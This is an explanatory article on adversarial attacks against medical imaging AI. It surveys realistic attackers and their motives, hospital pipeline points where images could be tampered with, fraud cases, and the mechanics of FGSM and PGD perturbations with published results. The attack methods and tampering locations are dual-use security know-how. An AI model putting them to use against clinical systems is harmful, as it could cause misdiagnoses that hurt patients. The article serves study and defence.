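# Adversarial attacks on clinical imaging AI: which attackers are realistic, and does laboratory robustness carry over to hospitals?

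## What is an adversarial attack on a medical imaging model?

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a deliberate change to an image that causes the software reading it to give a wrong answer. The software is usually a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by running the network on many labelled scans and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Hospitals use or test such networks to classify images (for example, by whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung), locate abnormalities, and outline organs or tumours.

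Researchers first demonstrated the weakness outside medicine, in spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial changes for neural networks, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) applied the method to clinical images in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and reduced the accuracy of all three to 0% with changes they judged invisible to people. Much of the later work on the security of medical AI has had the same focus. Of the studies that Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *SoK*, 43.8% concerned adversarial examples and 41.1% concerned diagnosis from images.

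### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

In a chest X-ray, a detector measures how much of the beam passes through the body at each point, and software turns the readings into a greyscale picture. A CT scanner takes measurements from many angles, and a computer calculates a stack of cross-sectional slices from them, a step called reconstruction. Neural networks now do some of the reconstruction, and *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes ways to show radiologists the AI-reconstructed slices beside conventional ones. A diagnostic model may therefore receive an image that another network helped to produce.

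The machine exports the image as a DICOM file. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard file format for medical images and the protocol that imaging machines use to exchange them. Each file holds the pixels and labelled fields, called tags, that record details such as the patient's identity, the type of scan and the machine that made it. The file goes to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores the hospital's images and delivers them to radiologists' workstations.

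Hospitals connect AI software to this traffic in different ways. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes the setup at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where scanners send every image to a router that reads the tags and forwards copies by rule. One copy goes to the PACS. If the tags match a rule for AI analysis, another goes to a server that runs the AI models. The rule for hip fractures, for example, selects plain X-rays with the study description "PELVIS" from a set of pilot scanners. Clinicians can also send a study to the server manually from the PACS. *Artificial intelligence for MRI diagnosis of joints* describes a hospital where images go first to the PACS and then to a local AI server. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*,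 the PACS sends CT studies to a cloud server.

On the server, preprocessing software selects the relevant images, adjusts their brightness values, crops them and resamples them to the size the network needs. This produces a grid of numbers called a tensor. The network then computes its output from the tensor, a step called inference. For a pelvic X-ray at UCSF, the output is "Fracture", "No Fracture" or "Hardware" for each hip, with a confidence score and a box drawn around the joint. The radiologist opens the result with a button in the PACS viewer.

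UCSF kept these results outside the clinical record because it was still validating the models. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes how, after validation, a model's results enter the PACS in routine use and can move a study up the radiologist's reading list. It also describes a more advanced set-up, in which a training server periodically retrains the model on radiologists' corrections and installs the new version.

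Someone with the right access could interfere at any of these stages. Where they do so determines whether the radiologist's image changes along with the model's. With a router arranged as at UCSF, the possibilities are:

| Where | What someone could change | Does the radiologist's image change? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, lens or detector | The scene, for example with an object in view | Yes |
| Scanner and reconstruction software | The picture before export | Yes |
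| Link from scanner to router | The DICOM file, pixels or tags | Yes |
| PACS | The stored image | Yes; the AI's copy changes only if the study goes to the AI from the PACS |
| Link from router to AI server | The AI's copy of the file | No |
| Preprocessing | The tensor | No |
| Model files or retraining data | The network itself | No |
| Link from AI server to viewer | The reported result | No |

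An intruder's location in a hospital's PACS network also determines how many patients they could affect. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, map the locations that would expose the images from one machine, all new scans, the whole archive, or the scans of a single physician.

NIST classifies tampering with a model's training data or weights as poisoning, and altering the inputs to a trained model as evasion. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

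### Perturbation, tampering and accident

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model err without changing the true diagnosis. For example, a model might report a normal chest from an altered X-ray in which a radiologist would still find a collapsed lung.

Content tampering changes what the image shows, for example by adding or erasing a tumour. The model may still be working correctly. If someone has erased a tumour, "no tumour" correctly describes the image but is wrong about the patient, and making the model more robust won't help. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) left tampering out of their experiments. They thought it the less likely attack because convincing fakes were hard to make and the algorithms could need large training sets,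 whereas faint noise is sure to leave an image looking real. That judgement is now dated, because *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to produce its adversarial examples. This blurs the practical line between tampering and adding noise, though the definitions stay distinct.

Models also make mistakes on images with accidental faults, such as when the patient moves, the exposure is wrong, or a metal implant causes streaks across a CT slice. These mistakes are probably far more common than attacks, but nobody causes them on purpose, and NIST leaves them out of its taxonomy.

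### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, because no experiment could disprove it.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a model with two possible outputs, these are the same on a single image, but the direction of the error still matters clinically because a missed cancer and a false alarm harm the patient in different ways. The attacker's capability covers which part of the system they can alter, by how much, and whether they can submit trial images and observe the output.

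Researchers usually divide knowledge into three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. They can compute gradients, which give for every pixel the direction of change that would increase the model's error.
- In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, such as its architecture or its training data, but lacks the weights.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and relies on the target's outputs or on a surrogate model, one that they train or download to stand in for the target.

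These labels are not used consistently. Finlayson and colleagues use "black box" for an attack that they built on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) lists the same study as grey-box, which also fits the definition in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision. NIST defines grey-box more broadly still, to include an attacker who has the model's weights and lacks only the training data. A successful attack reported as black-box may therefore have relied on considerable knowledge of the target model.

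Two studies can use the same label for different kinds of attacker. Bortsova and colleagues assume an attacker who wants any misclassification, can make subtle changes to the input and cannot query the target model. *When Background Matters* (2026) is about vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. It assumes an attacker who wants a wrong but plausible diagnosis, can alter the image, the question or both, and may be able to make a few queries.

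### Reading the numbers: ε, robust accuracy and AUC

Most studies limit how much the attacker may change any pixel. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i and x′ᵢ the altered value, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. The attacker may change every pixel by the full ε at once.

The size of a perturbation budget ε depends on the intensity scale. An ordinary 8-bit image has grey levels from 0 to 255, so 1/255 of the range is one grey level. Neural networks often take rescaled values, and papers often give ε on the rescaled version. Dividing ε by the width of the scale makes values from different papers comparable. Bortsova and colleagues used an ε of 0.02 on intensities from −1 to 1. That scale is 2 units wide, so the budget is 1% of the range, or 2.55/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ε would be 2% of the range, or 5.1/255.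 Finlayson and colleagues also set ε at 0.02 but don't give the scale when describing their attack, so their budget could be 1% or 2% of the range.

The size of a perturbation budget ε can be unclear even when it is written in 255ths, because it also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Ma, Niu and colleagues tested budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255 on images scaled from −1 to 1 (*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, 2019). If they applied those figures to the scaled values, the real budgets were half as large as stated.

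Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a model reads 940 of 1,000 X-rays correctly before an attack and 30 after it, its robust accuracy is 3%. The figure depends on the attack as well as the model, since a stronger attack might have caused errors on the remaining 30. Carlini and colleagues point out that the exact worst case is usually impossible to compute, so every published figure is an estimate based on the attacks the researchers tried. Chest X-rays are harder to score because one image can show several diseases. Ghamizi and colleagues propose counting how many of the model's k most probable labels match the k leading true labels, instead of marking each image simply right or wrong.

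AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means every diseased image scores above every healthy one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every diseased image scores below every healthy one.

A model can have high accuracy and a low AUC. The chest X-ray model of Ma and colleagues had an accuracy of 94% on unaltered images but an AUC of only 0.61. This can happen when most of the images come from healthy patients and the model labels almost every image "no finding". Ma and colleagues then attacked the model with projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small repeated steps along the gradient and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. At ε = 1/255, both accuracy and AUC fell to zero.

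An AUC of zero indicates that the attacker altered every image in the test set, knowing the right answer for each one and pushing the score the other way. If someone altered one scan in ten thousand, the hospital's overall AUC would hardly change.

In a control experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, adversarial perturbations did much more harm than the same pixel changes placed at random. They made the perturbations on a surrogate network, then shuffled the pixel changes within each one. On chest X-rays, PGD at their ε of 0.02 cut the target network's average AUC from 0.75 to 0.57, while the shuffled version left it at 0.75. Large enough shuffled perturbations did some harm too. On retinal photographs, at three times that ε, shuffled perturbations from the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.33 for the unshuffled ones.

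### What the standard laboratory test assumes

Ma and colleagues ran an experiment that is typical of the field. They trained a network on public images, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using full access to the weights. Tests like this give the attacker several advantages that the headline figure does not reflect.

Ghamizi and colleagues found 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray models from 2018 to 2021. Although they considered access to a particular hospital's model unrealistic, only five of the studies went beyond the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) still relies mainly on white-box attacks and lists this among its limitations. There is good reason to test this way, because white-box access permits the strongest attacks and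 so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. A defence that depends on secrecy also fails once attackers learn the secret.

The laboratory attacker can directly edit the tensor, the array of numbers that enters the network. Carlini and colleagues call this a common and often unstated assumption, and Bortsova and colleagues state it explicitly. Someone who tampers with a file in the PACS has less control, because preprocessing will then crop and resample the image. The file's precision also limits how small a change it can store. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, PGD cut accuracy on chest X-rays to 0.56% while changing each pixel by at most 0.3/255, less than a third of one 8-bit grey level. Saving the image in 8-bit form would round most of that change away, though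 a 12-bit DICOM file could store it.

A pixel-wise budget allows a faint change to every pixel but forbids a conspicuous change to a few, so it excludes both a sticker in the field of view and a painted-in tumour. Carlini and colleagues, who include the lead developers of FGSM and PGD, call this threat model "highly limited". They accept that a model that passes such a test may not be robust to realistic attacks, but argue that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against those too. The second claim is persuasive when the real attacker can do everything the laboratory attacker can, and more, but weaker when the attacker has only a DICOM file to work on and no access to the model's weights.

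Robust accuracy measures only the model's output, without a radiologist checking it. At UCSF, a radiologist would have the X-ray open beside the words "No Fracture" and could disagree. This protection is weaker where the model's output also determines the order in which scans are read, because a wrong score could delay a radiologist's first look at an urgent scan.

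## Who would attack an imaging model, and what access would they have?

An attacker needs a motive for causing a wrong reading and access to the image, the model or the result. Chang and colleagues sort the possible attackers in health care into patients, practitioners, companies that supply machine learning as a service, third-party organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. In their scheme, only the service provider has white-box knowledge. They expect the motive for evasion to lie with patients, practitioners and cybercriminals, who would usually have black-box or grey-box knowledge. Most published tests therefore assume an attacker with a service provider's access but the motive of one of these other groups. The large share of studies on adversarial examples in their survey does not indicate how often attacks happen.

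### The argument from fraud

The motive usually proposed for attacking an imaging model is money. Finlayson and colleagues made this argument in 2018 alongside their experiments, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed it in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science*. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate they cite puts medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Much of the dispute between doctors and insurers is over billing codes, which record the patient's diagnosis and what the doctor did. Some doctors "upcode", billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed, and insurers use software to catch them.

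The 2019 article also describes a milder version. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the choice of codes changes the insurer's decision.

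Finlayson and colleagues expected this contest to spread to images. An insurer that distrusts the codes may ask for a picture of the mole and have a model check it. A dishonest doctor might first send a picture of someone else's mole. The insurer could respond by checking that the image matches the patient, since retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarially perturbed image would pass that check because it comes from the right patient. If the doctor perturbs only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, an auditor who looks at the picture will struggle to prove the model wrong.

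The 2018 paper gives examples from three specialties, including dermatology. US dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model to confirm from a skin photograph that surgery was necessary, a doctor like that could add noise to the image to get the confirmation every time.

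In the radiology scenario, a company running a cancer drug trial could perturb chest scans so that a model measuring the amount of tumour reported a good response. The reward could be very large, since the reported median revenue for a cancer drug is $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

An insurer might attack an ophthalmology model if government rules obliged it to pay for eye surgery whenever the model confirmed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes). It could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified. An ophthalmologist who wanted more patients to qualify could attach an adversarial patch to the camera lens. This visible pattern, designed to control the model's output on any image, would make every patient test positive without anyone editing a file.

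### Does a model's output release money or approval?

All these schemes depend on a model whose output triggers a payment or an approval. In 2018 such models were mostly hypothetical, but Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would start to require algorithmic confirmation of some diagnoses.

US dental insurance has come closest to letting a model approve claims based on X-rays. Overjet, which sells image-analysis software to insurers, offers automatic approval of claims that meet an insurer's guidelines, for more than 350 procedure codes. Its customers include most of the ten largest US dental insurers, according to company text in Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of insurance intelligence platform*. Dentistry Today's *AI Helps Dental Insurers Find Waste and Fraud in Radiographs* describes a rival product from Pearl that approves the strongest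 claims automatically and passes moderate and weak ones to people. These are the vendors' own accounts, and they don't give the share of claims that a model approves mainly because of an X-ray. Human reviewers also remain involved. Overjet's *Dental AI for Insurers* quotes an insurer's dental director on how the software has sped up the work of the insurer's consultants.

This division of labour suits a fraudulent dentist, because a person may never look at the X-ray if the claim scores well enough. There would also be many borderline cases to exploit, since Overjet puts the consistency between human reviewers at only 60%. But if nobody will look at the image, the alteration needn't be invisible. The dentist could paint in decay, which is content tampering and requires no knowledge of the model. An imperceptible perturbation is better than this only if the insurer might check the image later,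 and even then the auditor would see a tooth that looks healthy or doubtful.

Drug trials fit the scenario less closely. In December 2025 the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH. It scores fat, inflammation and scarring in liver biopsies during trials of treatments for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. The European regulator, the EMA, has also qualified it. A pathologist reviews the whole slide alongside the AI's scores, accepts or rejects them, and is fully responsible for the final interpretation. If a sponsor altered the slides, the pathologist would still have to accept the resulting scores. Small changes in the scores might go unnoticed, because experts' scores already vary.

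Some screening devices work without a clinician reading the image. The FDA permitted the first in April 2018, for eye disease caused by diabetes. A positive result from such a device leads to an examination by an eye specialist, so it triggers a referral rather than payment for an operation. A false negative is more dangerous because the eye may go unexamined until the next screening. Insurers and, less often, patients are the ones with an obvious reason to want a false negative.

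### Motives and access, actor by actor

Patients rarely have access to a hospital's AI systems, but they control what they send in themselves, such as a photograph of a rash for a remote consultation. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a disease, or a false positive to move up a waiting list for surgery. Such a patient could send a friend's photograph or exaggerate their symptoms, neither of which requires understanding neural networks.

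Clinicians are better placed because they choose which images to submit and see the results, which amounts to query access. The owner of a small clinic also controls the camera and the computer, but clinicians seldom have the model's weights. Their motive needn't be greed. The *Science* article describes a hypothetical doctor who adds chosen phrases to a record so that an insurer's software will approve opioids for a patient who badly needs them. It is less clear whether any clinician would use an adversarial example. Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, was sceptical in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019): "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly."

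Court cases support him. Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, broke his patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers to show that the patients needed crowns, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, in *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022). The insurers assumed that the X-rays showed the teeth before treatment, and paid. Charmoli billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019, and the same office later announced a sentence of 54 months. Because the X-rays were genuine, a perfectly robust model would have correctly reported broken teeth and would not have protected the insurers. But the number of crowns was unusual, putting Charmoli at or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists every year from 2016 to 2019. A dentist who perturbed X-rays to justify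 as many crowns would have the same unusual billing record.

Other dentists have defrauded insurers without using images. One in Los Angeles billed for crowns and fillings that patients never received, in a $3.8 million scheme described in HHS OIG's *Los Angeles Dentist Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* (2019). Doctored images can also work, as in a 1999 experiment recounted by Dentistry Today. Researchers added decay, fractures and large fillings to dental X-rays and asked insurers to authorise treatment, and the insurers agreed in every case.

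Fraudsters have started to use AI to forge evidence rather than to attack imaging models. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes charges against two marketing executives over AI-generated recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products. The recordings supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people.

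Chang and colleagues think insurers may have the largest sums at stake. But insurers have little access to a hospital's models, so they would probably need an accomplice. An insurer that runs its own review software has no reason to fool it, since the insurer can change the approval threshold or refuse the claim. Trial sponsors have more opportunity because they handle the images before anyone scores them. They also have less conspicuous ways to improve a result, such as choosing a favourable comparison treatment or enrolling the patients most likely to respond.

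The AI vendor or cloud provider has the weights, receives the images and controls the software. Researchers usually assume this company is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the model properly but might snoop on private data. Chang and colleagues tested a worse case, in which a provider conspires with clinicians to make healthy patients look ill. They attacked BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text, and untargeted PGD at ε = 8/255 cut its robust accuracy to 5%. In practice, a dishonest provider could just change the reported diagnosis. White-box attacks make more sense for an employee who can copy the weights but can't alter the installed product, or for an outsider who has stolen them.

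Criminals outside the hospital start with no access. They get in through known weaknesses in PACS software, outdated versions of Windows, or staff who open a malicious email. Once inside, they could alter scans, but locking the hospital out of its systems is a proven way to extort money. In 2021, one click on a phishing email let ransomware into Ireland's national health service. The ransomware shut down IT systems across the country, and normal service took months to return, according to Healthcare in Europe. Only 8.2% of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed deal with attacks on the availability of AI models.

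In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno describes a hypothetical future attack in which criminals secretly corrupt a small part of a hospital's data, then demand payment for a list of what is still trustworthy. This would work whether or not any model misread the images.

States are the hardest attackers to assess. A capable intelligence service might obtain both a model's weights and access to a hospital's network, and it might want to disrupt a health service or harm a particular person. Speaking of doctors who might manipulate a cancer diagnosis, Finlayson told Axios that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person", and a state has more such alternatives than a doctor. A state that wanted a misdiagnosis would also have to mislead the radiologist, so adding or erasing a tumour, as the research program CT-GAN does in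 CT scans, would work better than adding faint noise. An attacker could instead poison the training data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) name a state, a vendor's employee or a competitor as the likely culprit if someone corrupted a commercial model shared by 50 to 200 institutions.

Side by side, the seven compare as follows:

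| Actor | Motive | What they can see | What they can change | Easier way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide a disease or move up a waiting list | Usually just the result | The scene, or photographs sent from home | Send someone else's photograph |
| Clinician or clinic owner | Fees, or treatment that an insurer would refuse | Images and results, sometimes with scores | The scene, the camera and files before submission | Upcode, or bill for work never done |
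| Insurer | Pay fewer claims | Submitted images and its own review model | Its copies of images and its approval rules | Refuse the claim or tighten the rules |
| Trial sponsor | Win approval for a drug | Trial images and reported scores | Images before scoring | Design the trial to favour the drug |
| AI vendor or cloud provider | A share in a fraud | Weights, images and results | Anything on its own servers | Change the reported result |
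| Outside criminal | Extortion | Whatever the break-in exposes | Stored images, and files in transit | Ransomware |
| State | Disruption, or harm to a chosen person | Possibly everything, including stolen weights | Possibly everything | Disable the hospital's network |

### Recorded incidents

As of December 2026, web searches of regulators' databases and incident databases turn up no confirmed adversarial perturbation of a clinical imaging model in use. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues also knew of none in health care. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight poisoning scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents".

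The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but the entries that look relevant mostly describe research. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study in which the researchers made the fakes themselves. OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), which is classed as a hazard, concerns a special report on language models in radiology.

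Outside medicine, people have attacked AI systems for profit. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS, which includes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. This is probably the "camera hijack" on an early version of the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, which lists eleven cases, none of them medical. If so, the attackers replaced the camera's video with their own, which is very different from computing a faint perturbation. MITRE's Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk at NIST, also gave examples of recent attacks on the computers that host AI, rather than on the models.

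An attack could still have gone unnoticed. Web searches don't reach every report in the FDA's database of device malfunctions and injuries, and those reports may be unconfirmed. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* says the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events involving a sinus-surgery navigation system since its maker added AI. A perturbed scan would produce what looked like an ordinary wrong answer, and investigators would have little evidence to tell the two apart unless the hospital had kept an untouched copy of the image. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore better evidence against frequent, large-scale attacks than against a few careful ones.

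### How much protection is a rare attack worth?

Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary images, so whether to use one depends partly on how often attacks occur. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) calculate when robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the fraction of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and unattacked inputs. If all errors are equally serious, the two models break even when z = A × p.

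If a model is 95% accurate and attackers target 1% of its inputs, the robust version is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. If they target one image in 10,000, the acceptable loss of accuracy is less than 0.01 percentage points. That limit rises to about 0.94 points if an error caused by an attacker counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one. The extra cost of training a robust model would lower both limits.

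Nobody has measured p for a hospital, and it is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Raff and colleagues expect more attacks on a fraud detector that deals with outsiders than on a model that an organisation uses internally. By that reasoning, adversarial examples are a greater threat to an insurer's claims software than to a model that reads X-rays beside a hospital's own radiologists.

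## What can an attacker do with the model's weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel of a scan to increase the model's error. The two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, use this calculation to alter the scan.

### How FGSM and PGD work

Developers measure a model's error with a loss function, L(θ, x, y). Its value rises as a model with weights θ gives less probability to the correct answer y for image x. During training, developers use backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight. An attacker can use it to calculate how the loss would change with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. The result is the gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel.

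Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses only the sign of each number:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever raises the loss. The size of the gradient doesn't matter because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with little influence is worth changing by the full amount.

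PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the perturbation budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, usually after adding random noise of up to ε to each pixel.
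2. Calculate the gradient for the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 100, ε is 2 levels and α is half a level. Four upward steps take it to 102. A fifth would take it to 102.5, so the projection returns it to 102. If changes elsewhere in the image then reverse the sign of its gradient, the next step takes it down to 101.5. FGSM can't make that correction because it calculates the gradient only once.

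PGD's repeated corrections make a large difference. Ma and colleagues used 20 PGD steps of ε/10, enough for a pixel to cross the whole allowed range. On skin photographs at ε = 1/255, their model's accuracy was 29.98% under FGSM and 0.43% under PGD.

PGD may still miss the most damaging perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much its result depends on the starting point by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The runs ended at different perturbations, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, which is the main argument for using PGD as a standard test. They could not rule out rare, much worse perturbations, and PGD can also fail on a model whose gradients are misleading.

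### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score called a logit, z. The model then converts the logit into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.02 (some positive, some negative), and ε is 1/255. If the attacker changes every pixel in the harmful direction, the logit moves by:

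50,176 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 3.9

A 95% probability of disease corresponds to a logit of about 2.9. The attack lowers the logit to about −1.0, or a probability of about 27%.

If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is √50,176 × 0.02 × 1/255, or about 0.018, and the probability stays at about 94.9%. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels. This is why shuffling a perturbation, as Bortsova and colleagues did, removes most of its effect.

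Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect in a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is much larger than the one in the example above, but these images have only 784 pixels, so there are fewer small changes to add up.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within separate regions of the space of possible images. If the argument were right, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The linear example therefore shows how tiny changes can fool a model, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks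 fail.

Part of the explanation may be that networks rely on faint patterns that people can't interpret. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used PGD to push training images towards randomly chosen wrong classes, then relabelled each image with its wrong class. A specialist would see ordinary images with incorrect labels. A network trained only on these images still scored 59.24% on unaltered microscope images of tissue (guessing would score 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing would score 50%).

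The patterns that PGD adds therefore contain information about the classes. Adversarial training discourages a model from using them, which lowered accuracy on unattacked tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, so the size of the effect may differ on full-resolution scans.

### The 2018 experiments on three medical models

Finlayson and colleagues attacked models for three tasks: detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), melanoma, and diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. Each model was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on public medical images.

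The white-box attack used 20 PGD steps with ε = 0.02 on the target model. The black-box attack computed the perturbations on a separately trained ResNet-50 and then fed the altered images to the target model.

They also made visible adversarial patches and optimised each one over the whole training set, varying its position and rotation, so that it would work on any image. As a control, they made "natural" patches from the real images that the model had assigned most confidently to the target class.

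Each cell gives the figures for retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, in that order. The last column is the model's average confidence in its answers:

| Images | Accuracy | AUC | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0%; 94.9%; 87.6% | 0.910; 0.937; 0.858 | 90.4%; 96.1%; 94.1% |
| White-box PGD | 0%; 0%; 0% | 0.000; 0.000; 0.000 | 100%; 100%; 100% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01%; 15.1%; 37.9% | 0.002; 0.014; 0.071 | 90.9%; 92.6%; 92.0% |
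| Natural patch | 78.5%; 92.1%; 67.5% | 0.828; 0.539; 0.482 | 80.8%; 95.8%; 85.6% |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3%; 0%; 0% | 0.000; 0.000; 0.000 | 99.2%; 98.8%; 99.7% |
| Black-box adversarial patch | 3.9%; 9.7%; 1.37% | 0.000; 0.004; 0.000 | 97.5%; 83.3%; 97.6% |

Under white-box PGD, the models gave a wrong answer for every image, with full confidence. A hospital that sent only low-confidence results for human review would have missed all of these errors.

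The natural patches show that covering part of an image does some damage by itself. On chest X-rays, they barely changed accuracy but lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, close to chance. Optimised patches did far more harm and almost completely reversed the model's ranking of the images. When the attacker lacked the target model's weights, a patch also worked much better than faint noise on melanoma, reducing accuracy to 1.37%, compared with 37.9% for the noise.

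The black-box attacker still had considerable advantages. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data. Attacks transfer less well when the training data differ. In the project's code repository, *adversarial medicine*, Finlayson also reported "big problems" in the datasets and did not trust them "for more than proofs of concept". The repository mentions nearly identical results on Inception, another common architecture, so the vulnerability was not unique to ResNet-50.

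### Are medical models easier to fool?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models are easier to fool than models for everyday photographs. At ε = 1/255, PGD succeeded on more than 99% of their retinal, chest and skin images. They cited earlier work in which attacks on photographs often needed an ε above 8/255.

This comparison is uneven because the attacks on photographs were targeted. Each had to produce one particular label, sometimes out of a thousand, while an attack on a two-class medical model only has to push the answer to the other class. The number of classes also mattered in Ma and colleagues' own untargeted tests. At ε = 0.3/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.56% on a two-class chest X-ray task and to 0.08% on a four-class one, where any of three wrong answers counted as a success.

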